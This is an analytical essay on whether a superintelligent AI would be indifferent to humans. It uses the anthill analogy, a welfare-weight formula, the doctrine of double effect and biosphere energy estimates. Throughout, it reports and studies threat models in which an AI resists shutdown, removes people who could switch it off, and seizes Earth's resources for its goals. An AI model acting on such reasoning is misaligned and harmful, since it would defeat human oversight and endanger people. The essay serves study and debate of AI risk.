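# Would a Superintelligent AI Cooperate with Humans or Be Indifferent to Them?

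## The parking lot analogy and the question it raises

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use the parking lot analogy to explain how a very capable AI could wipe out humanity without any ill will towards it. Builders pave over an anthill because it is where they want a parking lot. They do not hate the ants, but they give no weight to the ants' deaths. A superintelligent AI might treat people in roughly the same way.

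Building a superintelligent AI that doesn't hate people would not be enough to protect them, because an AI that gave them no thought could still be dangerous. Their survival would depend on the AI caring about them or having its own reasons to leave them alone or cooperate with them. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about whether a superintelligence would have any such reasons.

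The dispute has become public. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) traces the latest round of alarm to 8 September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from the AI company Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, then put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Franzen is more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill other people.

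### Atoms, dams, roads and skyscrapers

The earliest well-known version of the analogy comes from *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2006) and does not mention ants. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, wrote that "the AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", and added that it could find another use for the atoms in your body. The draft is dated 31 August 2006, and the published chapter appeared in the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008). The sentence ends a passage about an AI with molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom. Yudkowsky argued that such an AI would not need robot armies, blackmail or economic pressure, because it could rearrange the matter of the solar system to suit its goal, and that people would die as a result unless the AI took into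 account what happened to them.

In a Reddit Q&A reproduced in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015), a teacher of AI complained that the media presented the physicist Stephen Hawking's view as a belief in "evil AI". Hawking agreed that this was a misrepresentation: "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." He added that someone in charge of a hydroelectric project probably doesn't hate ants, but if there is an anthill in the region to be flooded, "too bad for the ants". Max Tegmark, the physicist who published the answers, tells nearly the same story in Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*. He says the ants met their fate because the operator's goals "weren't aligned with the goals of the ants" and the operator was more powerful.

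Elon Musk used a road instead of a dam in Chris Paine's documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?*. Musk was promoting the film on Twitter in April 2018, according to Ducharme (2018) in *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again*. Live Science's *Elon Musk Worries That AI Research Will Create an 'Immortal Dictator'* quotes him as saying, "We don't hate ants, we're just building a road. So, goodbye, anthill." In a later interview, Musk added that the image describes a risk and is not a prediction. Yudkowsky also came to use ants. In a 2025 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, quoted by Newport in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, he described a skyscraper being built on the site of an old ant heap and said, "we're not trying to kill the ants; we're trying to build a skyscraper".

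The parking lot is a common variant of the same image. *The Antification Risk* says that people who pave a parking lot do not weigh the suffering of ants, and it uses "antification" to mean the process by which people would similarly become too insignificant for an AI to consider. O'Reilly's *Strawberry Fields Forever* describes a real parking lot in California. It covers the strawberry farm of a man who lost the land when the United States government interned him and other people of Japanese descent during the Second World War. O'Reilly concludes that fears of AI are fears that it will act as badly as people have. The farm is a poor example of indifference, since the government interned its owner on purpose, but it shows that people have also done this sort of thing to each other, which the ant example obscures.

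Across the versions of the analogy, an AI could have two separate reasons to destroy people. In Yudkowsky's 2006 sentence, people are raw material, while in the anthill stories, the ants are merely on the building site and nobody wants them for anything. An argument against one reason may not refute the other.

### Goals and intelligence

A *superintelligence* is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including planning and persuasion. A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants because it helps reach a final goal. The parking lot is normally an instrumental goal, because shop owners want customers and customers need somewhere to park.

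"Want" here does not imply feelings. An essayist in the newsletter Notes from the Circus points out that a system can select actions that lead towards an outcome without feeling any concern for it. A machine with no stake in the future can still do something that ruins a person's life.

An AI is *misaligned* if its final goals differ from those its makers meant it to have. In an interview from the publisher Packt, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the worry as an AI "very competently pursuing an objective that differs from what we really want", without resentment or rebellion. An AI can be misaligned without being indifferent to humans. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants and get their satisfaction from killing anteaters. These humans farm anteaters over a large part of the land and drop them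 next to the colonies, so that there are always more to kill. It saddens the humans that some of the anteaters eat many ants first, so they are not indifferent to the ants, but they are badly misaligned with them.

Arguments about superintelligence rely heavily on the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Hawking gave a short version in the Reddit session when he said that an AI designed by people, unlike an animal that evolved, can in principle have any goals. The thesis is easier to accept on Bostrom's working definition of intelligence, roughly skill at finding means to ends, because that skill doesn't determine what the ends are.

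*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that most final goals give an agent reason to seek the same means, such as resources and its own survival. An AI whose final goal is to prove theorems and an AI whose final goal is to make paperclips would both benefit from more electricity, and neither could pursue its goal if someone switched it off. Hawking credited the point to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and added that it "can cause problems for humans whose resources get taken away".

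### The analogy as an argument

It is hard to argue with a picture. Written out as premises, the analogy becomes easier to test:

1. The AI is far stronger than people are.
2. It gives human welfare no weight of its own, so that people matter to it only as help or hindrance.
3. It wants something that people occupy or use.
4. Nothing that people can offer or threaten makes it worthwhile for the AI to spare them.

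Therefore the AI removes them.

A simple comparison shows how the premises fit together. Let *G* be what the AI gains by taking the land, energy or materials in question. Let *C* be what it gives up to take them, including the effort of overcoming resistance and anything useful that people would have gone on supplying. An agent that gives people no weight considers only these two quantities, so it removes people whenever *G* is greater than *C*. Premise 3 makes *G* positive, and premise 4 amounts to the claim that *C* is smaller than *G*. Premise 1 lowers *C*, since a much stronger party can overcome resistance with little effort. For the builders, *C* is close to zero because the bulldozer that levels the ground levels the anthill too, so even a small gain is enough for them to destroy it.

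However, an AI's strength alone does not settle whether premise 4 is true, because even a very powerful AI could lose by removing people who make something it needs. Indifference alone does not lead to harm either, because an agent with no concern for people leaves them where they are if *C* is greater than *G*.

The two claims from the previous section support different premises, and neither proves its premise. Orthogonality shows at most that a superintelligence *could* give people no weight. How likely developers are to produce such a system depends on how they build it. Instrumental convergence makes premise 3 plausible for many goals, but only if the system pursues its goals consistently. Notes from the Circus is right that a coherent account of a goal-directed system does not establish that any particular AI model has a stable objective that it will pursue as circumstances change.

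### Which premise the optimists deny

People who are not worried by the analogy disagree about where it goes wrong. Those who reject premise 1 doubt that anyone is about to build such a machine. Cal Newport compares the discussion to a bioethics lecture on fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus, given to an audience that has heard no reason to expect a dinosaur. He thinks the usual story, in which a slightly superhuman AI builds a smarter one and so on, avoids the question of how to build the first. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* likewise rejects the idea of a sharp transition to runaway superintelligence. It adds that AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it, because the same systems that could design a virus could also design vaccines or help avert an asteroid strike. That is a good reason to want capable AI under human control, but it has little bearing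 on what an AI would do without that control.

A commenter under Newport's essay, a safety researcher who also doubts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, replied that human brains work by algorithms of some kind. Once researchers find those algorithms, the commenter argued, chips could run them faster and at greater scale, and twenty years is long enough for several new approaches to AI. If tens of thousands of experts were spending billions on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, the commenter added, lectures on fences would be sensible. Newport's case also rested partly on the weakness of the coding models of 2025, evidence that quickly became outdated. By September 2026, as Franzen reports, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei was warning that AI could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

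People who think that humans can give an AI the right values, or that it will pick some up from them, dispute Premise 2. One participant in the online discussion *Help me to understand AI alignment* sets out a strong form of this hope, with some unease about who might act on it. The participant says that power corrupts humans but need not corrupt every possible mind, so an AI with good values could be trusted with great power. Someone can be this optimistic about what alignment could achieve and still think that a carelessly built AI would be a catastrophe.

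Others accept that the AI could be completely indifferent to humans but deny premise 3. Kornetzke (2026), in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, wonders why such a machine would stay on Earth, when the planet holds a tiny share of the matter and energy in a solar system full of asteroids and moons. Kornetzke also denies premise 4, because a superintelligence would have many alternatives to extermination. It could negotiate with people, deter them, manipulate them or make itself impossible to control. These alternatives are a reason to worry less about extinction, but they don't all involve cooperation, since humans could survive because an AI manipulated them.

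The remaining optimists focus on premise 4. In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'* (2026), the biophysicist Gregory Stock grants that within 200 years people might seem like ants to superintelligences, which could dispose of them "even inadvertently". He still does not believe the doomsday scenarios, and argues that people are too useful to discard. Katja Grace, writing for the research group AI Impacts, thinks humans might gain something even from trading with ants.

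*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* (AGI is artificial general intelligence) makes a more general argument in response to Bostrom's parable of sparrows who look for an owl chick to raise as their servant. It argues that agents with conflicting goals usually settle into mutual benefit, avoidance or indifference, and seldom into catastrophe. But this generalisation is about agents that are *mutually* powerful. Sparrows and a grown owl are not mutually powerful, and neither are ants and builders, so the argument supports premise 4 only if we give up premise 1.

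### What an animal comparison can and cannot do

Some critics object to all such analogies. Bostrom has used gorillas, whose fate now depends on what humans do, to illustrate the position people might be in with a more intelligent machine. An essay in Notes from the Circus replies that the comparison depicts helplessness without explaining how it would come about. An explanation would have to identify what the machine can do and how those abilities would give it power over people who may oppose it. Saying only that the machine will be "smarter" leaves this out, and the word has several meanings. It can mean high scores on familiar tasks, efficiency at learning unfamiliar ones, which is how the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence, or outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, which is OpenAI's standard. None of these is the same as being able to defeat every attempt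 at constraint.

This point is correct about premise 1. Nobody can learn from an anthill whether a machine will ever be to people what people are to ants, so the analogy alone cannot support that forecast. But Hawking used it to illustrate premise 2. The teacher had asked about evil machines, and he brought up the ants to show that a powerful agent can destroy a weaker one without malice. The comparison works for that purpose because everybody already knows that builders do not hate ants. Premise 1 needs a separate argument, and Hawking gave one when he argued that an AI better than humans at designing AI could go on improving itself.

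Even as an illustration of premise 2, the analogy is incomplete, because AI developers help shape an AI's motives, whereas the ants had no influence on the builders'. Conitzer calls the analogy "very much broken" in one respect, since humans and ants both evolved but humans create AI. Conitzer still uses it, but only to picture how a vast gap in understanding would look to the side that understands less. Ants also fare better in reality than in the stories, since they remain abundant even though builders destroy anthills.

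Many critics of the pessimists grant the first premise, in its conditional form, more readily than the other three. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, complains that the book leaves important assumptions undefended, but accepts that a superintelligence could probably kill everyone. The first premise also makes the others matter, since an AI that people can switch off at will has to get along with them whatever its goals are. The discussion below therefore mostly grants premise 1 and tests premises 2, 3 and 4. The main exception is the period when AI systems are gaining power but people still have some, because both sides may then have something to bargain with.

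## How indifference differs from malice

Premise 2 of the parking lot argument is about motive. It holds that a superintelligence would give human welfare no weight of its own, which is different from wanting people dead. A short formula makes the difference exact:

value = goal achieved + *w* × human welfare

An agent that follows the formula picks the option with the highest value. The goal term measures how far an option advances the agent's final goal, whatever that is. The welfare term is how well people fare under that option, multiplied by the agent's *weight on human welfare*, *w*. *Indifference* is a weight of zero. *Malice*, which means wanting people to suffer or die for its own sake, is a negative weight, so the agent counts a loss to people as a gain. *Care* is a positive weight, and *slight care* is a tiny positive one.

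The weight *w* covers only what the agent wants as an end in itself. If an AI keeps its engineers healthy because healthy engineers repair its servers, their health already counts in the goal term, and *w* may still be zero. The same is true of an AI that kills people because they are about to switch it off. So neither treating people well nor killing them is enough to determine *w*.

The formula simplifies a good deal by putting everyone's welfare on a single scale and assuming that the agent has one stable goal. It would need a separate term for deaths to describe an agent that wanted people dead but didn't care whether they suffered.

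### Two building sites

Suppose an AI can build on one of two sites. Site A is inhabited and yields 100 units of whatever the AI wants. Site B is empty and yields 99. Building on A lowers human welfare by 50, while building on B leaves it unchanged.

| Weight *w* | Value of A | Value of B | Choice if nobody pays | Payment that moves the AI to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (indifference) | 100 | 99 | A | more than 1 |
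| 0.05 (care) | 97.5 | 99 | B | none needed |
| −0.05 (malice) | 102.5 | 99 | A | more than 3.5 |

The indifferent AI ruins the people on site A for the sake of one extra unit, but anyone who can offer it slightly more than one unit can save them. In the terms of the earlier comparison, *G*, the AI's gain from taking the land, is only 1, because the AI has a nearly equal alternative. The caring AI counts the harm as a cost of 2.5 and goes to B unpaid. The malicious AI counts the same harm as a bonus of 2.5, so a payment has to make up for the bonus as well as the better site. (These sums assume that making the payment doesn't hurt people. If it did, the malicious AI would settle for a little less.)

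More generally, let *d* be the extra yield of the inhabited site and *H* the harm to people from building there. The AI will move if offered anything above *d* − *wH*. For the indifferent AI, *w* is zero and *H* drops out, so its minimum offer is just over 1 whether building on A harms people by 50 units of welfare or 50 billion. Nothing in its motive limits the scale of the harm. The minimum offer rises with the harm if the AI is malicious and falls if it is caring.

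How much an AI must care about humans to avoid harming them depends on how much it would have to give up and how much harm it would prevent. In the example, an AI builds on site B if it gives harm to humans any weight above 0.02. An AI with a weight of a trillionth would still build on site A, because it would give up only 0.05 units to prevent a harm of 50 billion.

Now suppose that only site B is available, and that the AI could also attack people elsewhere. By attacking, it would lose 1 unit and lower human welfare by 50. The indifferent AI leaves them alone, because attacking would leave it with 98 instead of 99. The malicious AI attacks, because it values the result at 100.5. It doesn't need land or materials from its victims, because it wants to hurt them.

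This affects how people could protect themselves. If the inhabitants of site A left before the building work began, the indifferent AI would have its 100 units and no reason to follow them. The malicious AI would sacrifice up to 2.5 units to hunt them down and do them the same harm. Offers also work less well against malice, but can still work. In the second case, offering the malicious AI more than 1.5 units would persuade it to call off its attack.

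A malicious AI might also prefer keeping people in pain to letting them die. If the dead have a welfare of 0, people leading ordinary lives 50 and people in constant pain −200, an AI that gives human welfare a weight of −0.05 values these outcomes at 0, −2.5 and 10. It would spend up to 10 units to keep people alive and in pain rather than let them die. An indifferent AI would spend nothing on this unless the people, or their pain, were useful to it, as they could be in forced labour or painful experiments.

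If two AIs have the same goal and the same options, the one that gives less weight to people's welfare never chooses an option that is better for people than the other's choice. If the AI with the higher weight rejects an option that is better for people, that option must be worse for its goal by more than its concern for people can make up. The AI with the lower weight has even less reason to choose it. But this holds only when the goals match. An indifferent AI that wants all the matter on Earth could do far more damage than a mildly malicious one that wants a modest library and would need a lot of resources to attack people.

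### Recklessness and contempt

Indifference differs from *recklessness*, though people often describe indifferent agents as reckless. Recklessness means ignoring a risk that one could see, and an agent with any weight can do that. Suppose the AI with a weight of 0.05 never checks whether anyone lives on site A. It values the site at 100 and builds there, as the indifferent AI does. Telling it about the inhabitants would stop it, but would not stop the indifferent AI, which may already have known about them.

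Ignorance and indifference are harder to separate in practice, because an AI that cares about people has a reason to check whether they are there. Suppose a caring AI would build on site A by default but thinks there is a 10% chance that people live there. If a survey found people, the AI would build on site B instead, which would save it 1.5 units of value. The survey is therefore worth up to 0.15 units to the caring AI and nothing to an indifferent one. So an AI that skips a very easy check on whether it is about to kill someone has given some evidence that it places little weight on human lives, although it may simply have misjudged the risk.

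*Contempt* is a low opinion of someone. It may lead a person to humiliate others for pleasure, which is malice, but people also look after those they despise, out of duty or habit. Indifference requires no opinion. Most builders haven't thought about ants enough to look down on them.

### Side effect, removal and exploitation

Writers who warn about indifference have deliberate harm in mind as well as accidents. Briefly's *Forget woke chatbots* quotes Yudkowsky on the New York Times podcast Hard Fork, where he argued that something very powerful and indifferent to you "tends to wipe you out on purpose or as a side effect". An indifferent agent could kill on purpose if killing were a means to some other end. Philosophers have long studied such cases through the *doctrine of double effect*, which holds that causing a serious harm as a means to a good end is harder to justify than causing the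 same harm as a foreseen side effect.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates the difference between intended and foreseen harm with two bomber pilots. The terror bomber kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve, while the tactical bomber attacks a military target and foresees that civilians will die. Both may kill the same number of people, and neither has to hate them.

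The philosopher Warren Quinn distinguished two forms of harm as a means in *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (Quinn, 1989). Exploitation is harmful agency that "benefits from the presence of the victim" (quoted in *Nonresponsible Killers*, McMahan, 2018). Removal is harmful agency that "aims to remove an obstacle or difficulty that the victim presents".

McMahan uses a case about a narrow, wobbly bridge to distinguish removing someone from harming them as a side effect. You are running from a murderer and have to cross the bridge, but a hiker is standing on it. If you shake the bridge to tip her off, you remove her. If you run across, foreseeing that she will fall but ready to leap over her if she hangs on, her death is a side effect. If you grab her and use her as a shield, you exploit her.

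An indifferent AI could harm people as a side effect, by removing them as a threat, or by exploiting them. Ants on a building site die as a side effect of the construction. An AI that killed people because they might switch it off would be removing them. Yudkowsky's 2006 sentence about atoms describes exploitation, because the AI would use the matter that people are made of.

These cases differ in what would happen if the people vanished before the AI acted. An AI that would have killed them as a side effect would carry on as before. One that meant to remove them would be better off, because it would no longer have to, and one that meant to exploit them would lose a resource. Moving away from the place where an AI is building would therefore protect people from being killed as a side effect. It would protect them from deliberate removal only if they also stopped being an obstacle, and an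 AI that wanted their atoms would follow them for as long as the atoms were worth the effort of reaching them.

Someone can kill deliberately and still care about the victim. McMahan opens with a soldier facing a boy of about 12, whose captors have drugged him, indoctrinated him and sent him into battle. The boy will kill the soldier unless the soldier kills him first. McMahan argues that killing someone who bears no responsibility for the threat he poses is normally wrong when it saves only one person. But a soldier who did it could grieve for the boy. McMahan also draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit to make a similar point about exploitation. Someone might kill one innocent person to save a great many others, but refuse to do it to save fewer, and make a substantial sacrifice to spare the victim pain. That person uses the victim but still treats them as someone who matters. In the formula,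 the willingness to make that sacrifice corresponds to a positive *w*.

The philosopher Helen Frowe argues that exploitative killing is wrong because it displays the attitude that the victim is a tool for other people's gain. McMahan replies that someone could hold this attitude without ever acting on it, and that the more serious objection is to the harmful use itself. His reply seems right for machines too, since the options an AI would choose matter more to the people it affects than whether it hates them.

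Calling a harm a side effect does not by itself excuse it. Defenders of double effect also require the good end to be in proportion to the harm, and they expect the agent to keep the harm small. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy endorses an argument by the political theorist Michael Walzer that agents must accept extra risk, or give up some benefit, to reduce the harm they foresee. Walzer's condition in effect requires an agent to give people's losses a positive weight, and the indifferent AI fails it at site A, where it won't give up one unit to spare people a loss of fifty.

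The line between means and side effect can also be hard to draw. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, discusses the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's objection that a terror bomber needs the civilians only to *look* dead until their government surrenders. His plan would work just as well if they were secretly safe in shelters, so on this narrow reading he doesn't intend their deaths. To solve this, Quinn asked whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something that serves its purpose and harms them, whether or not the harm itself is useful. He thought such involvement harder to justify because the agent presumes that "the victim is available for one's purposes", a concern closely related to human dignity.

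Bennett's observation is also useful outside the moral debate. An AI that wants to stop people from interfering has to make them unable to, and killing them is only one way to do that. An indifferent AI would use whichever method took the fewest resources, whether that was disarming them, cutting off their computers, or killing them. A malicious AI might kill them even if that took more resources.

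An observer who sees only the outcome may be unable to tell whether an indifferent or a malicious agent caused it. McMahan gives a pair of cases in which you ask your wealthy uncle to go out in a storm and close your car windows. There is a one-in-a-million chance that lightning will strike him, and it does. In one case you dismissed the risk as negligible, while in the other you sent him out hoping for lightning because you wanted your inheritance. The request and the death are the same in both cases. Likewise, both the indifferent and the malicious AI build on site A. To distinguish them, an observer would have to change the options, for instance by offering a payment of 2 units, which the indifferent AI would accept and the malicious one would refuse.

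Research by Joshua Knobe, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, indicates that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone who diverts a runaway trolley away from a rare wildflower and onto a track where a man is working. Many would be tempted to say that this person intended the man's death, although they might call it a side effect if diverting the trolley had saved five people. If an AI killed someone for a trivial gain, witnesses might well mistake its indifference for malice.

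### Whether malice needs consciousness

In ordinary speech, a malicious person is someone who hates the victim or enjoys the victim's pain. If malice always requires such feelings, only a conscious AI could be malicious, and some critics suspect that AI pessimists started talking about indifference to avoid having to argue that an AI could be conscious.

In November 2025, an essay in the online publication The Hinternet accused people who warn about AI, mainly Yudkowsky and Soares, of a "motte-and-bailey retreat", which means making a bold claim and falling back on a safer one under attack. According to the essay, the bold claim is that AI systems will probably develop malign intentions towards people, and the safer one is that it doesn't matter whether they do. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win and conclude, "That's between you and your dictionary."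 The essayist objects that we cannot predict what an AI will do without knowing whether it is conscious and really wants things, and that much of the pair's argument makes sense only if machines become conscious.

The charge fits Yudkowsky's record poorly. The essayist dated the retreat to roughly the previous two years, but Yudkowsky wrote that the AI "does not hate you" in 2006, and Hawking rejected the talk of malice in 2015. The essayist also grants that Yudkowsky never promoted the idea that machines were about to awaken. The objection about prediction is more serious, and it doesn't depend on who said what first.

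Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish three meanings of "conscious" in *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The three are real understanding, self-awareness and subjective experience, and they use the word only for the last. They argue that a superintelligence would have to be extremely good at modelling itself but probably wouldn't need to feel anything. If an AI spread its technology across the planet and killed everyone as a side effect, they write, whether it was conscious would seem "somewhat academic".

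In a companion piece, *Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the mechanisms of thought are separable from the feeling of thinking. The computer Deep Blue surpassed the best human chess players without, as far as anyone can tell, experiencing anything. They also cite AIXI, a one-line equation for an ideal reasoner that chooses actions by predicting their results. No step in the equation involves anything that looks like experience. They compare thought to a sneeze, which consists of muscle contractions as well as a sensation. A body without a brain could in principle go through the contractions alone.

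These examples are good evidence that planning doesn't require feeling in principle, but weaker evidence about machines people could build. Deep Blue had one narrow task, and nobody can run AIXI because it would need unlimited computation. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some subtler aspect of real-world thinking might require consciousness, and they present their view as a best guess.

Under the definition by weight, an AI with a negative *w* chooses options because they are bad for people, and it need not feel hatred or pleasure. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an imaginary time machine that performs random actions and resets the timeline until a chosen outcome occurs. If that outcome were human misery, the machine would produce it as reliably as any sadist, without having a mind. Whether to call the machine malicious is partly a question about words. Someone who thinks malice deserves blame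 may want to keep the word for beings that can feel, but the people living with the machine would be no better off. The machine-learning researcher Bastian Rieck makes this point in *Consciousness Is Overrated Anyway (for AI)* with the example of a boot, which hurts the person under it whether or not its wearer is conscious.

The essayist in The Hinternet could be right that consciousness matters for prediction, because it might influence the weight an AI gives to human welfare. A machine that could feel might come to sympathise with people or resent them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that being conscious is different from valuing consciousness, and they allow for a future in which conscious AIs kill everyone and then build a magnificent civilisation of their own. Consciousness may therefore change the odds of care or malice without guaranteeing either. Once the goal, the weight and the options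 are fixed, the formula gives the same choice whether or not the AI can feel.

Indifference requires less of an AI than malice does. A malicious AI, which gives human welfare a negative weight, must track how people are faring and act on that information. An indifferent AI can ignore human welfare except where it affects its goal. *Is the worry that AI will become malevolent or conscious?*, a page of answers to common questions about AI safety, treats malevolence as less central than indifference and describes the main worry as an AI with goals mostly unrelated to people. That indifference requires less is some reason to expect it to arise by accident more often than malice, but not a decisive one. Developers who try to make an AI care about people must give it some measure of how people are doing, and an AI that used this measure with the sign reversed would be malicious.

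## Why an indifferent AI could still destroy people

A superintelligent AI that gives no weight to human welfare would destroy people whenever it gained more than it lost by doing so. That depends on what people have that it could use, whether they could get in its way, and how easily it could destroy them.

In 2023, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, gave three reasons to think an indifferent AI would destroy people. The first was its use of energy. Living things store chemical energy, and an AI that burned them could think faster or launch spacecraft sooner. The Sun offers far more energy, but an AI that surrounded it with collectors could kill everyone by blocking the light that life on Earth needs.

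Soares argued that an AI could harvest both the Sun and the biosphere, and that the biosphere is worth taking as long as it yields more energy than the harvest uses up. He was replying to the common argument that an AI would go for the richer source and leave the poorer one alone.

Soares's remaining reason was that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be strong enough to threaten the first. He thought that taking humanity apart would probably be easier for the AI than making everything it owns safe against whatever people built next.

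The rivalry argument supports disarming people better than it supports killing them. Advanced AI needs chip factories, data centres and a lot of electricity, all of which are hard to hide, and an AI that could exterminate humanity could presumably shut those down instead. But it would then have to keep monitoring people for as long as they existed, which killing them would avoid. Shutting down enough of the world's industry could also kill a great many people, even if the AI didn't intend it.

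### How much energy the biosphere holds

Soares recalled that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on it, but he warned that he hadn't redone the calculation for years. His earlier paper with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), gives the same ratio, with about 100 million joules per square metre in living matter and about 10 million joules of sunlight per square metre of land each day.

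Other published estimates give a similar answer. *Human domination of the biosphere* (Schramski, Gattie and Brown, 2015) describes the Earth as a battery that photosynthesis has charged very slowly. According to *The Earth's Battery Is Running Low*, a Resilience article about their work, the living part of the battery contains 550 billion tonnes of carbon and 19.2 zettajoules (19.2 × 10²¹ joules) of energy. Most of it is in land plants. Spread over the world's 149 million square kilometres of land, the energy comes to about 130 million joules per square metre.

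*How does the Earth system generate and maintain thermodynamic disequilibrium* gives a total of roughly 100,000 terawatts for the sunlight Earth receives. That averages about 200 watts per square metre over the whole planet, or 17 million joules per square metre each day, so the living matter on an average square metre of land holds nearly eight days' sunlight. Soares's figure is about right for land but too high for the planet as a whole, because the oceans hold little living matter. Burning all living matter on Earth would release only about as much energy as the planet receives from the Sun in two days.

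Whether that is a lot depends on how big the AI's operations are. Resilience puts human energy use at half a zettajoule a year, so the biosphere could power an economy of today's size for about 38 years. The Sun radiates that much energy in roughly 50 millionths of a second. People and forests would therefore matter most as fuel to an AI still working on a human scale. But such an AI would find oil, uranium and sunlight easier to use than wet wood, and people might still be able to resist it.

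An AI that wanted energy would have more reason to clear a forest for the land than for the timber, much as people clear land to build a parking lot. In under six weeks, a solar panel that converts a fifth of the light falling on it would collect as much energy as was stored in the plants it replaced, and it would then keep collecting. Having cleared the forest, the AI could burn the timber too.

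### Why a large solar system does not help

Kornetzke doubts that a superintelligence would bother with the Earth when space has so much more to offer. This doubt is common, and Yudkowsky answered it in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, a 2024 essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He imagines an AI that has built a *Dyson shell*, a layer of collectors enclosing the Sun, and asks what the AI would lose by leaving a hole to let sunlight reach the Earth.

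The loss is easy to calculate. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc with a radius *r* of 6.4 million metres at a distance *d* of 150 billion metres. Its share of the Sun's output is the area of the disc divided by the area of a sphere at that distance:

π*r*² ÷ 4π*d*² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

That is about one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky compares it to $77 out of the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, which he puts at $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford to send a stranger $77, but he doesn't because he has no particular wish to. Random generosity wouldn't help much either. If he gave away his whole fortune $77 at a time, he would run out after about 2.2 billion gifts, and there are many more things than that to spend $77 on.

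Yudkowsky also points out that an AI that did want to keep people alive would need little energy to do it. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, less than a hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

(Soares expected the Earth to freeze inside or outside such a shell. That depends on where the collectors send their waste heat. Yudkowsky needs only the weaker claim that the light would come out as infrared, which plants can't live on.)

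Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a more general version of the point. Their model divides the universe into regions, and an agent decides what to do in each one with the resources it has. The agent is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there affects how well it achieves its goal. A "cheap lunch" is a plan that may need resources to start but returns all of them, as a solar farm does when it generates as much energy as was used to build it.

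Suppose an agent could take more resources from a region it is indifferent to than it would use up in getting them, and that these resources would let it do better elsewhere than it could without them. Then every best plan involves interfering with the region. Any plan that leaves the region alone could be improved by taking the resources, because the agent would gain elsewhere and lose nothing it cares about in the region. The result still holds if the agent cares slightly about the region, provided that the gain elsewhere is larger than the most that the region's condition could matter to it.

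"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" illustrates this with a toy universe made of ones and zeros. The agent wants as many ones as possible. It can burn a digit to get a unit of energy, then spend that unit turning a zero into a one. If it is indifferent to one region and there are enough zeros to convert elsewhere, it burns all but at most one of the digits in that region.

So abundance alone gives an indifferent AI no reason to spare anyone. But both the Arnault comparison and the proof assume an agent that can still do better with more energy. The model also counts only the final state of the universe, so the agent loses nothing by waiting, and it leaves out any resistance. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that an AI would leave people alone if stripping the Earth used more resources than it yielded. They find that condition implausible because people, with much weaker technology,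 already extract a surplus from the planet.

### The case that most goals call for more resources

Instrumental convergence is meant to show that an AI would want the extra energy whatever its goal was. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that, without special precautions, a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would develop these aims without being given them, because a robot that is off wins no games and a robot with more computing power plays better ones. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a paper from Omohundro's website, adds that the robot would have a use for money, since it could buy chess books and hire tutors.

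The argument takes four steps, and someone could accept the earlier ones and reject the later ones:

1. The AI has a goal and chooses its actions by how well they serve it.
2. Having more resources would help it achieve that goal.
3. The help is worth what it costs to get the resources.
4. Some of the resources are ones that people need, or people could stop the AI from getting them.

*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), an essay on the website of the Dutch research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, disputes the argument's first step. It objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the positions and moves its makers defined, so more computing power would not make the program look for ways to win that involve the outside world. This is right about ordinary chess programs, and it answers Omohundro's robot example if the robot is just such a program with an arm.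 The objection is weaker against a system that makes plans involving the wider world, as a superintelligence could.

Bostrom did the most to develop the steps about resources. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that an AI with advanced technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything, including faster computers, backup copies and defences. Exploiting space would take little effort, because an AI that could build one self-copying probe would not have to build the rest. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use resources from the rest of the galaxy to guard the planet and work out how best to run it. Bostrom writes that people "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources".

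Impatience wouldn't necessarily stop the expansion. An AI that cares less about distant gains also cares less about the resources it will spend in the distant future, so launching a probe in 100 million years looks as good a use of resources as launching one now. Bostrom allows for exceptions. An AI without the technology to exploit resources efficiently might not try, and one that had rivals of similar strength, or suspected that it did, would face strategic considerations that nobody yet understands well.

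### What the philosophers doubt

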